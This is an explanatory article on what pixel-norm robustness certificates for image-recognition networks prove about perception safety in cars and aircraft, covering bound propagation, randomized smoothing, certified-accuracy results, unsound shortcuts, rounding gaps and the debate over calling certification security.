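# What pixel-norm robustness certificates establish about perception safety in driving and flight

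## What pixel-norm certificates are and why their bearing on safety is disputed

A pixel-norm certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network that interprets images gives the same answer for one particular image and for every other image that differs from it by no more than a small numerical limit. Interest in such proofs grew after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a "hardly perceptible" change to a picture could make an accurate network mislabel it. Networks of the same family now find lane markings and pedestrians for cars, and aircraft makers are trying them out on runways and taxiways. The proofs have therefore become candidate evidence that such vehicles are safe, but researchers disagree about how strong that evidence is.

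### Images, distances and balls

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, called the image vector. Researchers usually scale the numbers to lie between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A greyscale pixel takes one number and a colour pixel takes three, for red, green and blue. A greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 1,024 numbers, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528.

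A pixel norm, or Lp norm, condenses the difference between two images' lists of pixel values into a single number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes. Suppose a picture has four grey pixels with the values 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, and a copy has the first pixel 0.03 brighter and the second 0.04 darker. The L-infinity distance between the two is 0.04, and the L2 distance is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. If all four pixels of the original are brightened by 0.04 instead, the L-infinity distance is still 0.04, but the L2 distance rises to 0.08 because L2 accumulates changes over pixels. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which uses the same 0-to-1 scale, cautions that no distance metric perfectly matches human judgement of how similar two pictures look.

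A pixel-norm ball is the set of all images within a distance ε (epsilon) of a given image. In the L-infinity norm with ε = 0.04, the ball around a four-pixel image whose first two values are 0.20 and 0.50 contains every image whose first value is between 0.16 and 0.24, whose second is between 0.46 and 0.54, and so on for the other two. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates the scale of the L2 norm for images of realistic size. A radius of 1.0 allows one value to change from black to white, ten values to change by 80 steps each on the usual 255-step scale, or a thousand values to change by 8 steps each.

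### Classifiers, adversarial examples and certificates

A classifier is a network that computes a score for each label in a fixed list and assigns the image the label with the highest score. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype classifier at Airbus that takes a small greyscale crop from a video filmed by a taxiing aircraft and labels it Aircraft, Vehicle, Person or, if it contains no object, Negative. A detector takes a whole camera frame and produces a list of boxes, each with a position, a size, a label and a score.

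An adversarial example is an input that someone has made or chosen to cause an error. In this literature, the phrase usually means, more narrowly, a slightly altered copy of an image, where the network handles the original correctly but not the copy. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the standard illustration, a photograph of a panda that the network labels correctly and a copy that looks the same to a person but gets a different label. Several algorithms are good at finding such copies. When a search finds none, however, the engineer does not know whether the ball around the image is free of adversarial examples or the search was too weak.

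A certificate settles that question for one ball. Write F for the classifier, x for the image and ε for the radius. The certificate is then a proof that

$$F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

No computer can test every image in a ball of realistic size, so certification methods either compute guaranteed limits on the network's scores or take a majority vote of its outputs on many noisy copies of the image. The vote gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability. The certified radius is the largest ε for which the proof succeeds at a given image. A failed proof is only weak evidence that an adversarial example exists, since many methods fail on balls that contain none. For a detector or a runway finder, the certificate must cover positions as well as labels, for instance by guaranteeing that an estimated runway corner moves by no more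 than a few pixels anywhere in the ball.

A pixel-norm certificate is local, meaning that it covers only the surroundings of one image. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists this among the main drawbacks of local robustness, since the property need not hold at unchecked points. A global version would limit how far the scores may differ between any two neighbouring images in a whole region, but it is much harder to prove. *CAMUS* (2019), a work on specifications for perception systems, treats global robustness as intractable to verify.

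The formula also doesn't use the true label. A network that answered Negative to every crop, including those with a person in them, would earn a certificate for every image at every radius. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make this point with a classifier whose output never changes. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and that have a certificate at a stated radius. If a network labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and the proof succeeds for 600 of those 900, its certified accuracy at that radius is 60%. Because this calculation requires true labels, researchers can do it for a test set but not for frames arriving from a camera on the road.

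### From a wrong output to a hazardous event

In a typical automated car, the detector runs on every frame, many times a second. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into objects with a position and a speed, and a planner uses those objects to choose a path. Some designs replace this chain with one network that turns camera images into steering commands. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists traffic-sign recognition, vehicle detection, lane segmentation and estimating the car's own position among the tasks that adversarial examples threaten. A camera-based landing aid works similarly. A network locates the corners or edges of the runway in the image, geometry turns them into the aircraft's position relative to the touchdown point, and the pilot or autopilot uses that estimate to fly.

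A wrong output is an error by the network on one image. A hazardous event is a condition of the whole vehicle in a situation where it can hurt someone, such as a car travelling at 50 km/h towards a person for whom it will not brake. Most wrong outputs do not lead to a hazardous event. Mistaking a van for a lorry does not change the need to stop, and if the detector misses a pedestrian in a single frame, the tracker can fill the gap. But if the detector misses the pedestrian for two seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h gets 28 metres closer.

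Correct labels do not rule out a hazardous event either. A detector may label a pedestrian correctly in every frame but set the lower edge of the box slightly too high, so that the planner places the person farther away than they are. A stop sign lying flat in the grass can cause a crash even if no classifier mislabels anything. Showing that a vehicle is safe therefore takes further arguments, beyond the certificate, about tracking, planning, other sensors and the crew. Defenders of certification accept this. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call it a "relatively unexplored question" whether a robust model makes the larger system behave safely.

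### The two positions

Critics hold that the errors that hurt people have little to do with tiny changes to familiar images and come instead from conditions in the world, such as low sun washing out a traffic light, a parked van hiding half a pedestrian, or a lorry lying on its side across the motorway when the training set contained nothing like it. A proof that covers only the immediate surroundings of an image engineers have checked gives no information about these scenes, which are far from any checked image. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make this case for cars in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Wind blows stop signs over, some junctions lack the sign they should have, and people wear shirts with road signs printed on them, so designers must build control systems that survive detection errors however robust the classifier is. They consider attackers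 an equally weak reason to pursue this kind of robustness, since someone who wants a car to run a stop sign can put a bag over it. They add that a network that gains robustness to invisible changes but loses accuracy on ordinary signs is not obviously the better one to install.

Defenders of pixel-norm certificates point out that a network is trained and tested on a finite number of examples, and its behaviour on any other input is extrapolation. Katz and colleagues, writing about autonomous vehicles, present robustness proofs as a way to require that a network behave "well" on those other inputs without a new specification for every product. Perception badly needs such a property because nobody can formally define what makes a patch of pixels a pedestrian. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) therefore defines a decision as safe if it stays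 constant in a neighbourhood where a human would see no change of class. Mangal and colleagues call pixel-norm robustness a "minimal requirement" for security-critical uses, reasoning that if a meaningless change flips the label, the network was relying on something other than the object. They also value proof because a certificate holds against every attack within its norm bound, including attacks nobody has yet devised. By contrast, Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than their inventors had reported.

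The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that the attacker usually assumed is both too weak, because real attackers are not confined to the norm ball, and too strong, because few real attackers control every pixel. Gilmer and colleagues accept small perturbations as a subject of basic research but dispute the security rationale for studying them. One of their co-authors, Ian Goodfellow, dissents in the paper from its emphasis on ordinary test error. He objects that benchmark test sets do not reflect the conditions of use, and that an error an attacker can find easily and repeat at will may matter more than its rarity would suggest.

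The remaining dispute is over whether robustness is a "minimal" requirement. Defenders take this to mean that failing it should count heavily against a network, even if passing it proves little. Critics doubt that failing should count heavily either, since a vehicle that tolerates wrong labels may be safe with a network that has no certificates at all. Industry had in effect sided with the critics when Mangal and colleagues wrote in 2023, since companies were deploying models they knew to be vulnerable and few had adopted certified ones.

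### Three claims that a certificate might support

Part of the dispute arises because people conflate three claims about what a certificate contributes to safety. Each claim requires different evidence, and any one could be true even if the other two are false.

According to the attacker claim, a certificate shows safety against someone who deliberately tampers with the input. If an attacker has altered a camera frame by at most ε, and the proof succeeds at radius ε on the altered frame, then the original frame lies inside the certified ball and would have received the same label. This argument assumes that the attacker kept to the budget ε, which the vehicle cannot check. Cullen and colleagues also object that the proof measures the distance to the nearest image with a different label, so an image that an attacker has already pushed well into the wrong class can receive a certificate too.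 A certificate on an incoming frame is therefore no sign that the frame is clean. The claim's usefulness for vehicles depends on whether real tampering, with stickers, projected light or altered signs, changes the image by no more than a radius that can be certified.

The natural-change claim extends the guarantee to changes that involve no attacker, such as weather, lighting or dirt on the lens. It can hold through containment, if the natural change is small enough to fall inside the ball. Elboher and colleagues model a change of brightness as the same constant added to every pixel. A shift of 0.1 lies within an L-infinity ball of radius 0.1, so a certificate of that radius covers it. In L2 the same shift has a length of 0.2 for the four-pixel picture and 3.2 for a crop of 1,024 pixels, so the certified radius must be at least that large. An engineer can also prove a statement about brightness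 alone, which is a named-change certificate. The claim can also hold through carry-over, since training a network until small balls become provable might improve its behaviour on fog or unfamiliar objects that lie far outside every ball. Mangal and colleagues cite research that suggests this, but no theorem about the ball implies it, so carry-over has to be tested by experiment.

The reliability claim sounds the most modest but may be the hardest to support. Safety engineers work with rates, such as failures per hour or per landing. For a classifier, the corresponding quantity is the probability of a wrong label over the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs the system meets in use. Huang and colleagues call this quantity risk and distinguish it from safety, which they define for one image at a time. Certificates could still help bound it. If the network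 labels an image correctly, and the true label is constant throughout the certified ball around that image, the network makes no error in the ball. If q is the probability that the next image in use falls inside at least one such ball, the probability of a wrong label is at most 1 − q.

The reliability argument depends on q, the share of future images that land in a certified ball. Certified accuracy instead measures the share of test images that have a certified ball around them. A network could have 90% certified accuracy while q is close to zero. Katz and colleagues suggest checking points drawn at random from a distribution thought to represent the inputs, but they expect this to only partly mitigate the problem.

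## What a certificate proves and how it is computed

The claims about attackers, natural changes and reliability all start from the same theorem. How far it supports each claim depends on its exact statement and the method used to prove it.

### The theorem and what it leaves out

A certificate for a classifier F, an image x and a radius ε is a proof that F(x′) = F(x) for every image x′ in the ball of radius ε around x. The engineer chooses the network, image and radius before the proof begins, and each new image needs its own proof. A single image in the ball that gets a different label would be a counterexample to this claim.

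Verification programs work with scores instead of labels. Suppose the network gives x the label A. The margin of A over a rival label is A's score minus the rival's score. The label stays A as long as every margin is positive, so a program has to show that each margin's minimum over the ball is above zero. With ten labels, there are nine such minimisation problems.

This statement omits much that matters on a road or a runway, including the true label. The guarantee therefore holds even if the correct label changes somewhere inside the ball, in which case the network is certain to make an invariance error there.

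The variable x′ ranges over lists of pixel values. No term stands for anything in the scene, such as the distance to a pedestrian or the speed of the car, or for the previous frame. The ball contains images that no camera would record, such as a street with every pixel value shifted up or down by exactly ε in a random pattern, and it may exclude the picture that the same camera takes a moment later.

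A verifier is a program that receives F, x and ε and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines the two properties used to classify verifiers. A verifier is sound if the theorem holds whenever the program returns "true". It is complete if the program returns "true" whenever the theorem holds. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but proves nothing. A program that searches for adversarial examples and returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete, but it is not sound because the search can miss an adversarial example. A safety argument needs soundness first, and completeness only reduces the number of images left undecided.

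### Bound propagation by hand

A network small enough for pencil and paper shows how a sound proof works. Take an "image" of two pixels, x = (0.6, 0.4), and an L-infinity ball of radius 0.1, so that x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The network has two hidden units,

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2),$$

where ReLU leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative number with zero. The margin of label A over its only rival, B, is h₂ − 2h₁. At the image itself h₁ is 0.2 and h₂ is 1.0, so the margin is 0.6 and the network answers A.

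Interval bound propagation carries a lowest and a highest possible value through each layer. The difference x₁ − x₂ is smallest at 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and largest at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.4. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does h₂. The smallest h₂ and the largest h₁ give the worst margin these ranges permit, 0.8 − 2 × 0.4 = 0. A margin of zero is a tie, so the proof fails at radius 0.1, but it succeeds at every smaller radius.

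This bound is too pessimistic because h₂ = 0.8 requires x₁ = 0.5, while h₁ = 0.4 requires x₁ = 0.7, and no single image has both. Interval arithmetic bounds the two hidden units separately even though they depend on the same pixels, a weakness called the dependency problem.

Linear bound propagation, the method behind the programs CROWN and DeepPoly, reduces the problem by keeping each unit as a formula in the pixels and inserting numbers only at the end. Inside this ball x₁ − x₂ is never negative, so h₁ is simply x₁ − x₂, and h₂ is x₁ + x₂. The margin becomes

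$$(x_1 + x_2) - 2(x_1 - x_2) = 3x_2 - x_1 ,$$

and its smallest value is 3 × 0.3 − 0.7 = 0.2. The proof therefore succeeds at radius 0.1.

The network is small enough for an exact calculation as well. For a ball of radius ε, the worst image is the corner with x₁ = 0.6 + ε and x₂ = 0.4 − ε, where the margin is 0.6 − 4ε. The margin reaches zero at the exact radius, ε = 0.15. At ε = 0.16, the image (0.76, 0.24) has h₁ = 0.52, h₂ = 1.00 and a margin of −0.04. The network classifies this image as B, so it is a real counterexample.

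| Radius ε | Interval lower bound | Linear lower bound | True smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.11 | −0.06 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.16 | −0.36 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

Linear bounds match the true minimum in every row, but this is specific to the example. At ε = 0.14 the difference x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.08 to 0.48, which includes the ReLU's bend. The program replaces the ReLU with a straight line above it, running from 0 at the left end of the range to 0.48 at the right end. The line touches the ReLU at the worst image, so the bound equals the true minimum. Where x₁ = x₂, the line gives about 0.07 although h₁ is 0. In a network with many layers such gaps accumulate, and the computed bound drops below the true minimum.

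### Branch and bound, and what a failed proof means

Branch and bound recovers some of the lost precision by splitting a hard problem into easier ones. At ε = 0.11, the interval method gives a lower bound of −0.06 on the margin, so it fails to prove robustness. Branch and bound splits the range of x₁ at 0.60 and repeats the same arithmetic on each half. For x₁ between 0.60 and 0.71, the margin is at least 0.89 − 2 × 0.42 = 0.05. For x₁ between 0.49 and 0.60, it is at least 0.78 − 2 × 0.31 = 0.16. The margin is positive on both halves, which together cover the ball, so the theorem holds at radius 0.11.

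Programs for realistic networks usually split on hidden units instead of pixels. At ε = 0.14, the unit h₁ is on when x₁ is at least x₂ and off otherwise. If it is off, the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.72. If it is on, the margin is 3x₂ − x₁, which is at least 0.04. The network is linear in each case, so the program needs no approximating line. The program keeps splitting until it proves every piece, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time and returns "unknown".

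Each split can double the work. A network with 30 units that might be on or off presents up to about a billion cases, and Szász and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids such growth in the worst case. Running the bounds on graphics processors has made branch and bound considerably faster, and an annual competition compares the programs on shared problems. Cullen and colleagues still judged in 2025 that bound propagation was infeasible for complex architectures and high-dimensional data. They also point out that it requires adding a penalty for loose bounds during training, so an engineer cannot expect a useful certificate for a detector that has already been trained without one.

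When a method fails to prove robustness, the result is "unknown". The interval method gives a margin of −0.06 at radius 0.11, but no image has that margin, because the calculation combines two pixel values that cannot occur together. Showing that the network is fragile would require an actual counterexample, and none exists at this radius. A certified accuracy of 60% means that the method proved the theorem for 60% of the test images, and some of the other 40% may be equally robust.

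### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoid reasoning about the network's interior altogether. They start with any classifier f, which they call the base classifier, and build a new one, g, by majority vote. Given an image x, add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every value, let f label the noisy copy, and repeat. The label that f returns most often is g's answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

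Suppose the winning label gets a share of at least p_A of the votes, and p_A is above one half. The theorem is that g gives the same answer for every image within an L2 distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and a lower bound of 0.99 on the share, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

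The proof considers the worst base classifier consistent with the observed share. When an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some copies cross into regions where f gives another label. Among all classifiers that give A to at least a share p_A of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes for A has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its share after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, a move of 1.0 leaves at least Φ(2.33 − 2) ≈ 63% of the votes for A, and at 1.16 the guaranteed share falls to one half. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger ball from the vote shares alone, because the flat-boundary classifier fails just outside it.

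The argument assumes nothing about f, so it applies to networks far too large for bound propagation, but the certified radius is small compared with the noise. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and σ = 0.5, a typical noisy copy lies at an L2 distance of about 194 from the original, while the certified radius is 1.16. Spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, a change of 1.16 is about 0.003 per value, less than one step on the 255-step scale. An L2 certificate for an image of this size is therefore a very weak L-infinity certificate. Cullen and colleagues treat this mismatch as a security gap, since an attacker can use a different norm from the one in the proof. Other researchers smooth over rotations or brightness shifts instead of pixel noise, which gives named-change certificates.

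Nobody can compute the vote share exactly, so the procedure estimates it. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then count its votes on 100,000 fresh copies and calculate a lower confidence limit on the true share. To reach a limit of 0.99, about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies must receive that label. The number of copies also caps the radius. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the limit is about 0.99993, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is at most about 1.9. With only 100 copies, the cap is 0.75.

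Computing one certificate on a single Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card took 15 seconds for a 32-by-32-pixel image from the CIFAR-10 benchmark and 110 seconds for a full-size photograph from the ImageNet benchmark. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at that speed would take over 1,500 hours of processor time. Certifying one second of video at 30 frames per second would take 55 minutes. Many processors can share the work because the copies of each image are independent, but a car has few processors to spare.

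Unlike bound propagation, this method can be wrong by chance. Cohen and colleagues set the failure probability at 0.001, so the procedure returns too large a radius in at most one run in a thousand. That allows an average of less than one invalid radius in a test set of a few hundred images, but it would allow about 108 per hour if a vehicle certified every frame at 30 frames per second. Lowering the failure probability to one in a million reduces the cap on the radius in the example only from about 1.9 to 1.8.

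The certificate applies to the voted classifier g, not the base classifier f. A vehicle that runs f once per frame gets no guarantee from the proof, and a vehicle that runs g has to compute the vote on every frame. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, a vote of 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, and the program abstained on 12% of images because the result was too close. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. They also warn that an attacker who stays inside the certified ball can force abstentions by pushing the vote close to a tie. The guarantee rules out a confident wrong answer in that case but not an abstention, so a planner still has to decide what to do with a frame that has no label.

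### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Smoothing gives useful certificates only if the base classifier is accurate on noisy images. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of training with noise on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. A network trained on clean images had a certified accuracy of 8.4% at radius zero, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Training with added noise raised it to 63.4%. The table gives their results for networks trained with noise, with L2 radii for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

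| Data and method | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard smoothing | 63.4% | 51.8% | 41.4% | 21.8% | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10, early stopping | 63.6% | 51.2% | 40.9% | 22.0% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble of networks | 68.8% | 60.1% | 48.4% | 29.5% | 9.2 |
| CIFAR-10, unequal noise | 83.3% | 80.6% | 78.4% | 74.0% | 9.4 |
| ImageNet, standard smoothing | 56.5% | 52.7% | 45.4% | 34.6% | 123.5 |
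| ImageNet, early stopping | 56.4% | 53.0% | 45.6% | 34.2% | 24.9 |
| ImageNet, ensemble of networks | 61.2% | 56.5% | 50.1% | 39.6% | 120.3 |
| ImageNet, unequal noise | 65.3% | 62.0% | 58.9% | 50.1% | 121.6 |

The comparison does not include every published method, and others may score higher. The rows for unequal noise come from UCAN, a 2025 technique that perturbs some parts of the image more strongly than others. It protects a stretched region instead of a round ball, so its radius is hard to compare with the radii in the other rows. The best of the other methods certifies about half of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, which corresponds to a third of one brightness step if the change is uniform over a 224-by-224 colour image. These are laboratory results for photographs of single objects. They show how well the methods work but are weak evidence about a pedestrian detector, which has to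 find many objects in one frame and place them correctly.

### Fast methods and whether their guarantees survive

Voting is slow, so researchers have looked for shortcuts, and whether a shortcut is sound depends on what it replaces. The early-stopping method in the table still runs the real network on real noisy copies, but it stops counting once it has enough evidence. Its statistical limit remains valid even though the stopping time depends on the data. On CIFAR-10, it cuts the time from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds with almost no change in certified accuracy.

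Lin and colleagues propose a method that runs the network once instead of on many noisy copies of the image. It approximates the effect of noise on the scores with a straight-line formula, fits a simple probability distribution to the result, and draws its 100,000 samples from that distribution. This takes 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, and they report speed-ups of up to 494 times on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer. They say the method preserves the formal guarantee, but the confidence limit covers only the error from sampling the fitted distribution. The reported radius does not account for the gap between that distribution and the network's real votes.

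The fast method's own results suggest that the gap is large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, it gives a certified accuracy of 85.4% at radius zero, compared with 8.4% from real sampling. At radius zero, a certificate requires only that the winning label has more than half of the votes, and 100,000 real votes would confirm this for nearly every image where it is true. Unless the two figures come from quite different networks, most of the fast method's certificates must be false for the voted classifier. Its speed is therefore no reason to expect valid certificates on board a vehicle.

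Park and colleagues treat the same problem more carefully. They train a second network to predict the vote shares from a single clean image, then use held-out images to measure how far its predictions exceed a lower limit from real voting. They use these measurements to set a fixed safety deduction, which they subtract from every later prediction before computing the radius. On CIFAR-10 the method certifies 70.3% of images at radius zero, compared with 70.9% for real voting with 10,000 copies. It saves enough computation to make up for its set-up after 50,000 to 100,000 images.

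Their guarantee is valid, but it holds on average over images that resemble the held-out ones. In the main results the failure allowance is 25%, so as many as one radius in four may be too large. They also test allowances down to 1%. Because the allowance is an average, failures could cluster on difficult images such as night scenes without exceeding it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the input distribution undermines the guarantee and may require a new calibration. Cohen and colleagues' procedure doesn't assume that new images resemble earlier ones, because its failure probability applies to each image separately, however unusual.

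A September 2026 recertification in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examined the released image code of AuditVotes, a smoothing method that discards noisy copies on which the network is unsure and counts votes only among the rest. The code puts a class's share of the remaining votes into the usual radius formula. This shortcut is invalid because the theorem applies to the share of all noisy copies, and the proportion that survives the filter varies as the image changes.

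Suppose the filter discards 90% of the copies and label A gets 90% of the remaining votes. With σ = 0.25, putting this filtered share of 0.9 into the formula gives a radius of 0.32. But only 9% of all copies were kept and labelled A, while 1% were kept and labelled otherwise. The sound calculation that Khilji and colleagues derive uses those two shares and gives a radius of 0.12.

The certificates for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images were recomputed from the same noisy copies. At radius 0.5, the released formula gives a certified accuracy of 60.07%. The sound formula gives 32.02% for the same filtered classifier, and ordinary smoothing without the filter gives 39.17%. The filter therefore made the model harder to certify, although the released formula showed a large improvement. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that imitates the original, the released formula gives 44.14%, the sound formula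 17.52%, and smoothing without the filter 23.95%.

The inflated radii are false for at least some images, not merely unproven. Khilji and colleagues chose 128 images before running the model and searched inside each claimed ball for a label change. They found one for 12 of the images, at distances between 86% and 99% of the claimed radius, and confirmed all 12 with fresh samples. The set of images was small and the search could miss changes, so 12 in 128 is not an estimate of how common the problem is. They also show that some filters permit a sound certificate, given a proof that the set of copies the filter keeps has a certain geometric property.

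### When the proof is about a different network

Even a correct proof describes a mathematical function with real-valued weights and exact arithmetic, while the vehicle runs a program that rounds. Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100 but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Graphics processors split long sums among many units and may combine the parts in a different order on each run, so the same network can give slightly different scores for the same image.

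Most sound verifiers account for rounding only to make sure that their bounds contain the result of exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues show that these bounds may still not contain what the deployed program computes. They built networks that behave normally under one numerical precision or order of operations and misbehave under another. One digit classifier had a test accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. They tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers on 100 images, and every configuration missed the hidden behaviour in the precision-dependent network and in the hardest of three order-dependent networks. Jia and Rinard (2021) had also exploited floating-point error to mislead verifiers, but according to Szász and colleagues, that attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precisions.

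The result is more a warning about sabotage than about everyday rounding. Szász and colleagues designed these networks to deceive, and the hardest one did not misbehave in any of the eight software and hardware settings they tried. In an honestly trained network, rounding normally shifts a margin only slightly, which matters only where the margin is already close to zero. A carmaker that relies on a certificate to vet a supplier's network is in a worse position, because the certificate could be correct for the mathematical function while the installed program does something else.

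They suggest keeping the conditions of use fixed. If the deployed program always performs the same operations in the same order, and the verifier follows that order, precision and rounding rule, interval bounds enclose the program's actual output. They offer no verifier that works when the order varies at random, and they expect one to need much more computation. They also mention the alternative of fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit. A vehicle maker that relies on such a proof would have to redo it after any change of chip or numerical library.

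Smoothing has the same difficulty, because a computer also generates the noise with limited precision. In one of their experiments, Khilji and colleagues used exact outward rounding to check the step from vote counts to radii, but they state that this check does not cover generating the noise or running the model.

The ball surrounds the numbers that enter the network, but software between the camera and the network may first adjust exposure, crop, shrink and compress the picture. These steps can enlarge a small change at the sensor, so a guarantee about the raw camera signal also needs a proven limit on how much they enlarge it. Khilji and colleagues make this point for smoothing, where the preceding steps determine the image to which the noise is added.

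### The case against calling it security

In a position paper published at a machine-learning conference in 2025, Cullen and colleagues conclude from such gaps that certification may currently provide more "security theater" than security, because words such as "guarantee" lead users to expect protection that the theorem does not give. A company that believes its model is certified against adversarial examples may omit other defences. They point out that an image already altered by an attacker can earn a certificate, and they argue that publishing certificates can help attackers. The radius around an image shows how far an attacker must search to have any chance of finding a different label, and they cite their own earlier work in which certificates guided an attack. They therefore recommend that only people with trusted access to a model should see its certificates.

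The paper answers two objections. The first is that any improvement helps, even if it falls short of complete security. The paper replies that a false sense of safety may divert effort from stronger measures, which would cancel the gain. The second is that researchers build these methods for technical users, who understand the limits. The paper replies that people without this background will eventually rely on the results, and that a certificate without a clear account of its scope invites misuse. The paper does not measure how users react to certificates, so its argument about complacency is plausible but not supported by evidence.

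Their logical argument is sound, but it applies mainly when a vehicle or a web service computes a certificate for an incoming image whose true label nobody knows. It has less force against certified accuracy on a labelled test set, where the engineer knows the right answer and the origin of the image. Mangal and colleagues' earlier defence, that no attack within the norm bound can change the predicted label of a certified test image, still holds there.

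Cullen and colleagues also claim that the only reliable and actionable information a certification method may currently provide is the absence of a certificate. The worked example casts doubt on this, at least for bound propagation. The interval method fails to certify radius 0.11 for an image that is robust to 0.15, so a missing certificate may reflect loose bounds rather than a weak network. A missing certificate is more informative with smoothing, because it means the vote was close or the base network was unstable under noise.

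The paper also calls for certified radii to be reported with context, which matters for vehicles. Researchers report radii for a handful of benchmark datasets, but a practitioner cannot tell from an L2 radius of 2 alone what it protects against. All the images in one dataset might lie within a distance of 2 of each other, while in another no two clean images might be that close. For a camera on a car or an aircraft, the missing context is the distance between a certified image and images of the same scene in different light or a fraction of a second later.

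## How far real changes in a scene move an image in pixel norms

Whether a certificate covers a natural change depends on how far the change moves the image vector, which is easy to calculate for many common changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual input size for classifiers, has 150,528 values. If every value changes by the same amount d, the L2 distance is d × √150,528, or about 388d. One grey level is 1/255 of the scale from black to white, so adding one grey level to every value moves the image by about 1.52. A uniform shift of about 0.66 grey levels therefore reaches an L2 radius of 1.0.

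For images of this size, researchers mostly certify L2 radii between 0.5 and 3 and use L-infinity budgets between 1/255 and 8/255. Brightening the image by a tenth of the scale, as when the sun comes out from behind a cloud, moves it by 38.8 in L2, about 13 times the largest of those radii, and by 0.1 in L-infinity, about three times the largest budget. A patch of 22 by 22 pixels covers less than 1% of the image, about as much as a leaf on the windscreen might. Changing the patch by 0.5 moves the image by 19 in L2 and 0.5 in L-infinity.

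| Change to a 224-by-224 colour image | L-infinity distance (grey levels) | L2 distance | Inside an L-infinity ball of 8/255? | Inside an L2 ball of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding every value to a whole grey level | 0.5 | 0.44 | yes | yes |
| Random noise, standard deviation 1 grey level | about 4.5 | 1.5 | yes | yes |
| 1 grey level added to every value | 1 | 1.5 | yes | yes |
| 8 grey levels added to every value | 8 | 12.2 | yes | no |
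| 0.1 added to every value | 25.5 | 38.8 | no | no |
| One pixel turned from black to white | 255 | 1.7 | no | yes |
| One full-height edge of contrast 0.5, moved sideways by one pixel | 127.5 | 13.0 | no | no |
| 22-by-22 patch changed by 0.5 | 127.5 | 19.1 | no | no |

### Why the two norms disagree

Two of the changes in the table each fall inside one ball and outside the other. Adding 8 grey levels everywhere is a faint change, and its L-infinity distance is 8 levels however many pixels change. Its L2 distance combines the changes in all 150,528 values and is four times the radius of the largest L2 ball in common use. A single pixel that flips from black to white, like a dead spot on the sensor, has the largest possible L-infinity distance but a small L2 distance, because the other values stay the same.

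An L2 certificate for an image of this size implies only a weak L-infinity certificate, and converting in the other direction loses even more. An L-infinity certificate of 8/255 implies an L2 certificate of only 0.031, because an attacker limited by the L2 norm can put the entire perturbation into one value.

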